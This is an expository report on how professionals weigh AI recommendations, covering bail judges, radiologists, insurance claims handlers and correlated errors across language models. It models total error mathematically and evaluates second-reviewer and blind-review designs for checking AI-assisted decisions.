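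A recommendation that judges follow only some of the time can increase disagreement. Suppose ten judges consider the same low-risk defendant, and three would release him without money bail. Of the 45 possible pairs of judges, 21 disagree. If two more judges then follow a recommendation to release him, the judges split five to five and 25 pairs disagree. Fewer pairs disagree than at the start only if at least eight of the ten follow the recommendation. Kentucky's average rose over a similar range, from 31% to about 46%, but it combines many different defendants, so it does not show whether judges disagreed more about the same defendant.

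It remains uncertain whether risk scores have made judges' decisions more alike, because none of these results directly compares the spread of decisions before and after a tool arrived. The indirect evidence gives little reason to think they have. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges in Virginia differed widely in their attitudes to risk assessment, how well they understood it, and whether and how they followed it.

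Judges can override the tool without creating noise if they all apply the same standard. If every judge in Virginia reduced young offenders' sentences by the same amount, the sentences would differ from the tool's recommendations but would not vary between judges. The state could then build that standard into the tool.

### When overriding is right

Professionals often have information that the AI lacks. The radiologists benefited from clinical history, and the best bail judges appear to have benefited from the details in their reports. Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges about what they considered when setting money bail. The more accurate judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the less accurate ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

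A 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova gives evidence that people can also recognise a faulty score. It examined hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. The staff saw a risk score for each report, but a technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared how staff responded to correct and incorrect ones. Although staff did not know about the fault, they were less likely to follow the tool when the score on the screen was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval.

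If the county had automated the decision, those wrong scores would have taken effect unchecked. It probably helped that staff could compare the scores with other information about the family. An error which that information didn't reveal would have been harder to resist. The study shows that people resisted mistaken scores, but it doesn't show that their overrides of correct scores were wise. It is compatible with the bail results, because someone may be good at spotting a score that makes no sense and still be poor at improving on a sensible one.

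### Following too much and too little

The radiologists in the table reached a final estimate of 53% whether the right answer was 40% or 80%. They combined the evidence the same way in both cases, so they followed the AI too closely when it repeated what they already knew and not closely enough when it added something new. It would therefore be misleading to call a profession simply too trusting or too sceptical.

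The choice of cases also affects what researchers find. An experiment that counts how many wrong recommendations radiologists accept can reveal automation bias, but not how much good advice they disregard. One that includes mostly accurate predictions can reveal both. The mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong AI recommendations misled radiologists, is therefore consistent with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that radiologists usually give an AI too little weight. AI assistance also affects individuals differently, with 48% of the radiologists in the newer experiment becoming more accurate on average.

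Judges also follow some kinds of recommendation more often than others. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city accepted most recommendations to release but rejected more than half of those to detain. *Ghosting the Machine* recounts that judges in Kentucky ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

Finally, the same judge may treat the same advice differently when the consequences of departing from it change. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but soon afterwards returned to their usual habits. Misconduct rates barely changed, so the extra compliance did little to make their decisions more accurate.

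## When an AI suggestion lowers total error and when it raises it

The more weight professionals give an AI's answer, the more they agree with one another, whether or not the AI is accurate. Their accuracy improves only if relying on the AI removes more error than it adds.

### The error of an assisted judgement

A claims handler's own valuation can miss the right value in two ways:

own answer = right value + b_H + e

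Here b_H is the handlers' bias, which they all have in common, and e is this handler's individual deviation. The deviations average zero and have a standard deviation of σ, which is the noise. The valuation tool's answer has a similar form:

AI's answer = right value + b_A + u

The tool's bias, b_A, is its average error over many claims. Its error on a particular claim differs from b_A by u, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ across claims. Everyone who opens the same file gets advice with the same u.

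A handler who gives the tool a weight of w ends up with (1 − w) times their own answer plus w times the AI's. Putting in the two expressions above and subtracting the right value leaves the final error:

final error = [(1 − w)b_H + w·b_A] + (1 − w)e + w·u

The last step is to square this and average over handlers and claims. Because e and u average zero and are unrelated to each other, the cross terms disappear:

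total error = [(1 − w)b_H + w·b_A]² + (1 − w)²σ² + w²τ²

The part in square brackets is the bias of the final answers, a blend of the handlers' bias and the tool's. The second term is the handlers' remaining noise, now (1 − w) times its original size, and the third is the claim-by-claim error they adopted from the tool.

In the invented example below, amounts are in thousands of dollars. The handlers have no bias and a noise of 20. The tool's τ is 10, and the handlers give its suggestions a weight of 0.8.

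| | No tool | Tool 5 too high on average | Tool 30 too high on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0 | 16 | 576 |
| Handlers' remaining noise² | 400 | 16 | 16 |
| Error² taken over from the tool, claim by claim | 0 | 64 | 64 |
| Total error | 400 | 96 | 656 |
| Spread between handlers | 20 | 4 | 4 |

One tool cuts total error by about three-quarters, and the other raises it by nearly two-thirds. An insurer could not tell from a noise audit which tool it had bought, because the spread would fall from 20 to 4 with either one.

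### How much weight a flawed tool deserves

The tool that is 30 too high has a total error of 1,000 on its own (30² + 10²), against 400 for an unaided handler. It can still help. When the handlers have no bias, advice lowers total error at any weight below

2σ² / (σ² + b_A² + τ²)

For this tool the limit is 800 divided by 1,400, or about 0.57. The best weight is half the limit, about 0.29, which reduces total error to 286. That is lower than the error of either the handler or the tool alone, because their errors are unrelated and partly cancel. For the tool that is only 5 too high, the limit is above 1, so relying on it, even completely, does not raise total error.

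Suppose the insurer has the worse tool and its handlers give it a weight of 0.3. If managers press them to follow it more closely and the weight rises to 0.8, total error increases from 286 to 656. The change might still look like a success, because the spread between handlers falls from 14 to 4.

A biased tool can even correct the handlers' own bias. If handlers price claims 20 too low and give a weight of 0.4 to a tool that prices them 30 too high, the two biases cancel out. The insurer would be relying on luck, though, unless it had measured both.

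### Relying on the AI at the right times

Real people don't give every suggestion the same weight. In another invented example, the handlers again have no bias and a noise of 20. The tool is off by 10 on half the claims and by 50 on the other half. The average weight given to the tool's suggestions is 0.6 in every row.

| Weight when the tool is off by 10 | Weight when the tool is off by 50 | Total error |
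|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 532 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 253 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1,117 |

Without the tool, total error would be 400. With the same tool and the same average trust, error can fall considerably or nearly triple, depending on whether the handlers rely on the tool less when it is wrong.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment in which online workers did different tasks with the same kind of AI help, which was 73% accurate. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. If they had chosen blindly between their own answer and the AI's, they would have scored between 73% and 81%, so they must often have been able to tell which answer to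 trust.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI on it. If they are right, people who are weak at the task have the most to gain from an accurate AI but are also the worst at noticing its mistakes.

### What changes when the assumptions fail

The formula holds only if a handler's errors are unrelated to the tool's. But both work from the same file, so a misleading note from a physiotherapist may push both estimates too high. A correlation of r between their errors adds 2w(1 − w)rστ to total error. With the better tool in the first example and an r of 0.5, total error rises by 32, from 96 to 128. Professionals who overlook this correlation, as the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did, are likely to choose the wrong weight.

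Squaring the errors also affects the comparison. If errors follow a bell curve, the average error size in the first example is about 16 without a tool, 8 with the better tool and 24 with the worse one. The ranking stays the same, but the worse tool looks less harmful than it does when errors are squared. The ranking can reverse when errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other. In a cancer clinic, for example, an AI that flags too many tumours may raise the total squared error and still save lives.

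A third assumption is that everyone gives a suggestion the same weight. If people weight it differently, a suggestion far from their own answers can increase noise, so the worse tool could add even more error than the formula predicts.

### Why shared error does not average away

When an organisation combines several people's judgements of one case, only some of their errors cancel out.

| Source of error | Averaging several people's answers on one claim | Adding up many claims |
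|---|---|---|
| Handlers' individual noise | Cancels | Cancels |
| The tool's error on a particular claim | Remains | Cancels |
| The tool's bias | Remains | Remains |

Across 100 claims from the first example, the overpayments and underpayments that handlers make without a tool largely offset each other, and the insurer's total bill is typically wrong by about $200,000. With the tool that is 30 too high, handlers overpay by an average of $24,000 per claim, or $2.4 million altogether. Offsetting errors reduce the error in the insurer's total but don't help individual claimants, because each receives only one payment.

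Suppose a panel of several people assesses the same claim and their answers are averaged. The table compares the total error of that average without a tool and with the better tool, which is only 5 too high.

| | One handler | Average of five | Average of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 400 | 80 | 33 |
| With the better tool | 96 | 83 | 81 |

The tool makes each handler far more accurate, but it makes a panel of twelve less accurate because all twelve take on the same error. The panel result assumes that the handlers have no bias of their own. If they all tended to price claims 10 too high, five handlers with the tool would be more accurate than five without it, with a total error of 103 compared with 180.

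Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for how many independent people a group of k similar ones is worth:

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors. Twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias only about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would.

Arbuzov uses "noise" and "bias" differently from Kahneman and colleagues. "Noise" means only occasion noise, and "bias" means everything that stays with an evaluator, including level noise and the lasting part of pattern noise. The twelve evaluators are therefore people with nearly the same habits of harshness or leniency, perhaps because they trained together. Averaging their answers cuts occasion noise to 0.29 of one person's but barely reduces their shared bias. The 0.9 is an illustration, and Arbuzov acknowledges that nobody has yet estimated the model's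 bias figures from a real panel.

An AI suggestion can create such a correlation among people whose errors were previously uncorrelated. When handlers give the better tool's suggestion a weight of 0.8, their errors correlate at 0.8, even excluding the tool's constant bias. By the same formula, twelve of these handlers are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

Data on human forecasters suggest that seeing the same information contributes more to shared errors than learning the same methods. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analysed a large forecasting tournament. Forecasters given the same randomly assigned training shared no more errors than those with different training. But pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Team membership may not have been random, so something else about the teams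 could explain part of the difference. An AI answer that everyone sees is more like a teammate's forecast than a training course.

A noise audit does not detect errors that evaluators share. To measure these, Arbuzov proposes having the same evaluators score cases with known answers several times. The repeated scores separate occasion noise from lasting errors, and comparing each evaluator's scores with the known answer for each case shows which lasting errors the evaluators share.

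### Different models, similar mistakes

Giving an insurer's handlers tools from different suppliers reduces shared error less than one would hope, because language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This may be partly because some wrong answers are nearly right and accurate models are especially likely to choose them.

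Models also tend to make the same mistakes on questions of professional knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but a vote could not identify which one.

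Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula as Arbuzov to nine models from seven families. The models classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would almost never all have been wrong together. On these tasks, groups of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent people, so human judges also share errors, but less than the models do.

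Choosing more accurate models may do more good than choosing more varied ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false claim, where p₁ and p₂ are their separate error rates:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept a given false claim 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this to 4.2%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 3.3%, while halving both error rates instead reduces it to 2.0%.

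Gorbett and colleagues measured these two average correlations for pairs of models from the same family and from different families. They read the models' judgements from the models' internal activity, and found that mixing families had a small and inconsistent benefit. It lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the activity, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

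They also found a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the correct answer. If two models, asked about each claim separately, both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they must both be wrong about the same claim. The check misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

Models do not necessarily all fail on the same questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 17 models were all wrong on 5.2% of the questions in a mathematics test, but on a graduate-level science test, at least one of 52 models was right on each of the 130 questions they had all answered. The paper also proves that correlations between pairs of models cannot show how often a whole group fails together, so an organisation that wants to know this has to count the questions that every model gets wrong.

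### When a whole industry uses similar models

Shared error can also spread between institutions, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises a 2021 theoretical result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, they can be worse off overall even if it is better than anything each of them had before. In hiring, for example, a strong applicant whom one firm overlooks may be noticed by the next, but only if that firm ranks applicants differently.

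Kim and colleagues tested these effects in a simulated job market with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% of applicants received no interviews. If the firms had instead ranked applicants randomly and independently, almost everyone would have received at least one. If all the firms used the same model for the same job, they would all interview the same quarter of applicants.

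Similar models also had benefits in the simulation. Firms hired the best applicants most reliably when they all used the newest models, which made correlated errors but were also more accurate. Applicants who found a job were happier with it when every firm used one model, because those it rated highly could choose among several offers. Applicants whom the model underrated were worse off as a result, and applying to more firms did little to help them.

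Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that some people are more likely to be shut out everywhere when firms all use the same algorithm. One reason is that firms have vacancies to fill. If a firm's preferred applicants go elsewhere, it moves down its list, so about as many people find jobs as before. This argument suits hiring better than lending or insurance, where a company can turn an applicant away without leaving a vacancy.

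It is unclear how far the models' shared errors have already spread to human judgement. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 events whose outcomes were known, and the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. That figure probably overstates their shared failings, because two forecasters who sensibly give an event a 60% chance will both appear wrong by the same amount if it does not happen.

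Spiro then looked at 179 questions on a public forecasting site that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The human forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but the general movement toward the truth explained the shift. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The site's forecasters were also more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' answers.

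### Assisted people compared with people and AI alone

According to the formula, people with AI advice can do better than both unaided people and the AI alone. In experiments, they usually beat only the unaided people. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023 and mostly using older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

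Where people were better than the AI, the combination of the two beat both by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone. In the 171 results that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did 0.35 worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced this shortfall to 0.20.

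These averages combine outcomes as different as speed, accuracy and creative quality, so they cannot predict how an AI would affect a particular claims office. The agents could also have misread some studies. A model from a different company checked samples of their work, but Vaccaro and colleagues point out that models from different families may make similar errors.

A low weight on the AI's advice could produce this pattern by itself. In the first example, total error was 400 for an unaided handler and would be 125 for the better tool alone. At a weight of 0.3, about the average in research on advice, handlers' total error would be 207, much lower than if they worked alone but higher than if they adopted the tool's figure. They would need a weight above 0.52 to beat the tool. People who rely on the AI at the wrong times could produce the same pattern, and the averages do not show which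 problem is more common.

Dividing the work may help. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The review also found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 review had found no such effect. Neither finding shows that dividing the work or giving explanations caused the improvement, because the experiments that did so also differed from the others in other ways.

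Medical evidence on language models is still limited. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten suitable studies published by mid-2025. Just two could be combined to estimate the effect on diagnostic accuracy, and the estimate was too imprecise to show whether the AI helped or harmed. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians working with it did not always do better than it did.

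## Whether a second reviewer really challenges the AI

People who see the same wrong AI answer take on the same mistake, and averaging their judgements does not remove it. Many organisations deal with this risk by having a second person check the first person's work. The check helps only if it is a reviewer challenge, a real test of the judgement by someone with the knowledge, time and authority to change it.

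### Three kinds of review

In the back-injury claim, the valuation tool showed 140 because it included the cost of an operation that the driver had cancelled. Suppose a handler has valued the claim at 130 and a supervisor must now review it.

The quickest way for a supervisor to review a payment is to read a summary, see that the handler and the tool roughly agree, and approve it. But the handler's figure came largely from the tool, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

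The supervisor could instead check the file with both figures already on the screen. The supervisor might then find the cancellation letter, since all the evidence is available. But 130 looks plausible beside 140, so the supervisor has little reason to read as far as page forty. The supervisor is also likely to move toward the tool's figure for the same reasons the handler did.

In a blind review, the supervisor receives the bills, notes and letters without the tool's figure or the handler's, and values the claim from scratch. Someone then compares the supervisor's valuation with the handler's. The supervisor may still miss the letter, but the tool won't be the cause. Hiding only the tool's 140 would not be enough, because the handler's 130 would still pass most of the tool's mistake on to the supervisor.

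All three kinds of review put two names on the file. The first two also tend to produce few disagreements. A manager may take this as a sign of good work, though disagreements would be just as rare if both people had followed the same bad advice.

### What the second person adds

We can calculate the difference using the formula for total error. As before, the handlers have no bias of their own and a noise of 20, the tool's error varies by 10 from claim to claim, and anyone who sees the tool's figure gives it a weight of 0.8. The insurer pays the average of two people's valuations.

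If both people see the tool, averaging shrinks only their remaining individual noise, from 16 to 8 in squared terms. With b_A as the tool's bias:

total error, both see the tool = 0.64 × b_A² + 64 + 8

If the second person works blind, the tool's error enters only one of the two valuations, so its effect on the average halves. Squaring turns a half into a quarter:

total error, one works blind = 0.16 × b_A² + 16 + 4 + 100

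The 16 is the tool's claim-by-claim error, the 4 is what remains of the first person's noise, and the 100 comes from the blind reader, whose noise of 20 also counts for half.

| Who values the claim | Tool 5 too high | Tool 30 too high |
|---|---|---|
| One person who sees the tool | 96 | 656 |
| Two people who both see it | 88 | 648 |
| One who sees it and one who works blind | 124 | 264 |
| Two people who both work blind | 200 | 200 |

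A second reviewer who sees the tool's advice reduces total error by 8 in either column, which is a very small share of the total when the tool is bad. Replacing that reviewer with a blind one adds 36 to the error if the tool is good and removes 384 if it is bad. The two arrangements are equally accurate when the tool is 10 too high. An insurer that didn't know which of the two tools it had bought would do better with blind review if the chance of having the bad one were above about 9%.

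Blind review adds error when the tool is good, partly because both valuations get equal weight. If the insurer gave the blind valuation only a fifth of the weight, total error would be about 77 with the good tool and 436 with the bad one. Both are lower than when two people see the tool, although an equal split protects better against a bad tool.

In practice, reviewers usually approve or query a figure instead of averaging it with their own. Suppose the insurer sends a claim to a third person whenever the first two valuations differ by more than 20. If everyone's errors follow a bell curve, two people who have both seen the tool's figure will almost never differ by that much, however wrong the tool is. If one of them hasn't seen it, about 60% of claims would go to a third person when the tool is 30 too high. About 37% would go even when it is only 5 too high, because unaided people disagree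 a lot anyway. Keeping one reviewer blind to the tool would therefore find many more mistakes, but somebody would have to look into a large number of false alarms.

### Finding a bad tool from 25 claims

An insurer that cannot afford a blind review of every claim could still use a small sample to test the tool. It would pick 25 claims at random, have one handler value each with the tool, and have another value it blind. On a single claim, the gap between the two figures is:

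gap = 0.8 × b_A + 0.8 × (the tool's error on this claim) + 0.2 × (first person's deviation) − (blind reader's deviation)

The terms after the first average zero, so if the tool is 30 too high, the average gap should be about 24. The squared spreads of the other three terms are 64, 16 and 400, which total 480, so the gap on one claim has a standard deviation of about 22. Averaging over 25 claims divides this by five, giving a standard error of about 4.4. An average gap of 24 is more than five times the standard error, which is far too large to attribute to chance.

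If the second readers had also seen the tool's advice, the expected gap would be zero with any tool, and the insurer could not identify the bad one however many files it double-checked. Even with blind readings, small errors are hard to detect. A tool that is only 5 too high produces an average gap of 4, and the insurer would need about 120 claims for that gap to reach two standard errors.

The gap also shows only that the tool and the handlers differ. An accurate tool used by handlers who price claims 30 too low would produce the same 24. To find out whether the tool or the handlers are wrong, the insurer would have to go back to the files or wait for court awards.

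### Two people watching the same aid

Most experiments on checking have tested people who could see the automated answer. Linda Skitka, a psychologist who helped to define automation bias, studied whether a second person reduces it. Her report for NASA, *Automation*, compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on a simulated flight. The students had to keep a symbol on a moving target, watch gauges and report each time they passed a point on a map. An automated aid told them when something needed a response, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

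Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either number. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) is the journal version of the study. A parallel NASA study of professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

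The pairs resembled many real review arrangements. Both people had to monitor the flight, but both could see the aid's messages, and the co-pilot also had to solve 75 multiplication problems. Only the pilot pressed the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed a mistake still had to persuade the pilot. People also tend to try less hard when they share a task. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which groups of three, watching a screen for brief flashes, made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

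Skitka told some participants that they *must* check the aid's instructions, not just that they could, and showed some the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Neither measure reduced errors significantly. Participants who were taught about automation bias and how to avoid it followed fewer wrong instructions, an average of 2.59, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training and 3.31 after the order to check. But they missed just as many unannounced events as the others, perhaps because nothing on the screen reminded them to look for what the aid had left out.

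Another experiment in the same report suggests why a colleague who can't see the aid's advice might do better. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of six events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed an average of 0.18. A second crew member without the aid would probably have noticed most of these events, although Skitka did not test such a crew. But students with the aid did better over the whole session, because it was right about most events.

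The participants were students in a laboratory in the 1990s, and a study of this size could have missed a modest benefit from the second person. More recently, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. They also gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy. A reviewer who does the same may add little new evidence and still disregard some of the AI's good advice.

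### Reviewers who know that an AI gave the grade

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether reviewers are more careful when they know that a result came from a machine. In the study, 1,339 teachers in Greece each saw a student's exercise already graded 5 out of 10, then entered the grade they thought it deserved. A random half were told that the 5 came from a colleague, and the rest were told that it came from an AI.

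The 5 was always wrong, and the teachers could easily have worked out the fair grade because a list beside the exercise marked each of its five answers as correct or incorrect. The 5 was too harsh for the teachers who saw four correct answers, where the fair grade was 8, and too lenient for those who saw one, where it was 2.

| | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
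|---|---|---|
| Grade too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Grade too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Teachers corrected harsh grades less when they believed that an AI had given them. The raw difference was about 14%, which rose to 22% when Goulas and colleagues adjusted for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics. This belief made no significant difference to how much teachers corrected lenient grades.

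The errors were large under both labels, which is more worrying than the difference between the labels. The 5 was three points from the fair grade, and teachers' final grades were on average 1.4 to 1.9 points from it, so roughly half of the error remained after an expert had reviewed the grade with the answers in front of them. The 5 may not have caused all of the remaining error. No group graded the exercise without seeing a grade first, and a teacher who wanted to encourage a weak student might have given more than 2 anyway.

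The AI label's effect on harsh grades seemed to be concentrated among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers were uncertain, but they give an organisation little reason to assume that its keenest AI users will be its best reviewers.

It is less clear why the label mattered. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as competent, yet on average the teachers rated it as less able than a colleague. They gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying that choice. In real marking, reviewers rarely have a list of which answers are right. Without one, they might defer more to the AI or rely more on their own judgement.

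### When the AI does better work than its checker

A reviewer who is less capable than the AI can make its work worse. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), a trial at Yale with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, seems to show this. Merali gave participants either no AI or one of thirteen language models and asked them to do typical tasks from their profession. Experienced people in the same field graded the results out of 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled the participant's payment from $15 to $30.

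On tasks that involved only analysis and writing, people scored an average of 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whether the model was weak or strong. Merali also had the models do the same tasks alone. The models' scores rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best models averaged more than 6. People using the weakest models scored higher than the 3.3 to 3.7 those models scored alone, but people using the strongest models scored much lower than those models did alone.

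Merali concludes that people made the best models' work worse. The experiment does not quite establish this, because the AI-only answers came from a separate exercise. Participants may have asked poorer questions and never seen an answer that would have scored 6. The trial is also only indirect evidence about second reviewers, because participants were doing the work with a chatbot, not reviewing a finished product. Each year of progress in the models did cut the time people took by about 8%.

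The trial still raises a problem for any review in which the checker has the final say. A person whose own work would earn 3.5 may not recognise why an answer worth 6 is better, and may "correct" the parts they would have written differently. Blind review reveals that the person and the AI disagree, but someone still has to decide between them, and a less capable reviewer's answer should not automatically be chosen.

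People can still contribute when an AI does much of the work. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that checked whether published social science findings could be reproduced. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let it lead with minimal human oversight. The teams that let ChatGPT lead did worst at catching errors in the research, and those that used it as an assistant did no better than those that worked without AI.

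### AI as a "third eye" for assessors

An AI can also support people who check one another. Universities use such checks in moderation, where assessors compare their marks and discuss what the standard requires. *AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment* (Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of an AI agent as a "third eye" in this process at an Australian university. The assessors were marking portfolios in which trainee teachers present lesson plans, students' work and their own reflections. Marking one portfolio normally takes three to four hours.

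The agent drafted feedback on each criterion and had to support every claim with a citation or an exact excerpt from the portfolio. Assessors could accept, change or reject its suggestions, and had to explain why when they disagreed. Ersozlu and colleagues report that marking took less time and felt less demanding, and that moderation became more consistent and fairer.

Only six assessors took part, and they marked different portfolios with and without the AI, so the study can't establish that the AI caused the improvement. Assessors would also be expected to mark more consistently when they all read the same draft, whether or not the draft is right. The excerpts are useful because an assessor can check in seconds whether a quoted lesson plan supports the claim. But the agent chooses what to quote, so an assessor who checks only the excerpts will catch claims that the portfolio contradicts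 and miss anything important that the agent overlooked.

Assessors could stay more independent by recording their own marks first and using the agent's draft only in the discussion. The draft would then be another opinion to test their marks against, rather than everyone's starting point.

### "Effective challenge" in American banks

Banks have used statistical models for decades, and in 2011 the Federal Reserve issued guidance calling for "effective challenge" of them, meaning critical analysis by objective and informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. Under the guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence, so a reviewer needs a reason to look for faults, enough knowledge to find them, and enough power to get somebody to act on them.

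On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced that guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge but describes its requirements as expertise, independence, and "organizational standing and influence". It lists independence where the earlier guidance listed incentives, but a reviewer from another department, who has no stake in defending the model, may also have no particular reason to find fault with it. The new guidance also makes the quality of a model's validation depend on how rigorous the review is, so formal separation within the bank is not enough.

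The revised guidance is weaker than people familiar with its predecessor might expect. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, confirmed in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with the guidance, though regulators can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers a conventional credit score but not a chat assistant that summarises a loan application.

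The OCC (2026) has since addressed those systems in a framework for its bank examiners, issued in the autumn. It suggests more direct human oversight and more independent validation where a failure would do more harm, and lists "independent challenge" among the forms of assurance that examiners may consider. According to a footnote, the OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a person then "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. That description does not show how thorough the review was.

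In banking, effective challenge applies to the model as a whole, not to each decision made with it. An expert might compare a credit model's predictions with what borrowers later did, which can reveal a bias that no loan officer would notice from one application. The 25 blind readings would test the claims tool in a similar way. But a model that passes such a test can still be badly wrong about one applicant, so a bank also needs someone who can question individual cases.

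### Time, information and authority

Reviewers need enough time to form their own view. If the first handler spends an hour on a claim and the supervisor has three minutes, the supervisor can only judge whether the figure looks reasonable. To find out whether the tool is biased, it would be better to review one file in twenty properly than to glance at all of them. A quick look at every large claim may still be worthwhile for catching a single disastrous payment.

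A blind reviewer should see the evidence but not the AI's answer. Removing the tool's figure but leaving its two-page summary defeats the purpose, because a summary that omits the cancellation letter can lead the reviewer to the same mistake. The reviewer needs the original documents and, where possible, facts the tool never had. A reviewer who can phone the physiotherapist may be more useful than one who rereads the same notes, much as clinical history helped the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment.

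A second reviewer has authority if their disagreement can change the result. Skitka's co-pilots could not press the buttons themselves, and a junior reviewer whose objections go back to the handler for a decision similarly has little influence. Giving the blind reviewer the final decision would also be a mistake, because an unaided valuation is often less accurate than an assisted one. A third person who sees both valuations and the reasons for each can resolve a large difference by looking for the document that explains it.

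### Keeping the skill to disagree

All of this assumes that people can still do the work without the AI. The best-known evidence that they may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can develop into bowel cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help detect adenomas. The doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The share of unassisted colonoscopies in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

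The drop of six percentage points is large for experienced doctors over such a short time. But the study was observational and compared two periods, so something other than exposure to the AI, such as different patients or busier clinics, could have caused the drop. Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have become less attentive when it was off rather than lost the ability to recognise an adenoma. A tired or distracted doctor needs better working conditions rather than the practice needed to regain a lost skill. The study also can't show how long the effect lasts or whether it occurs in other professions.

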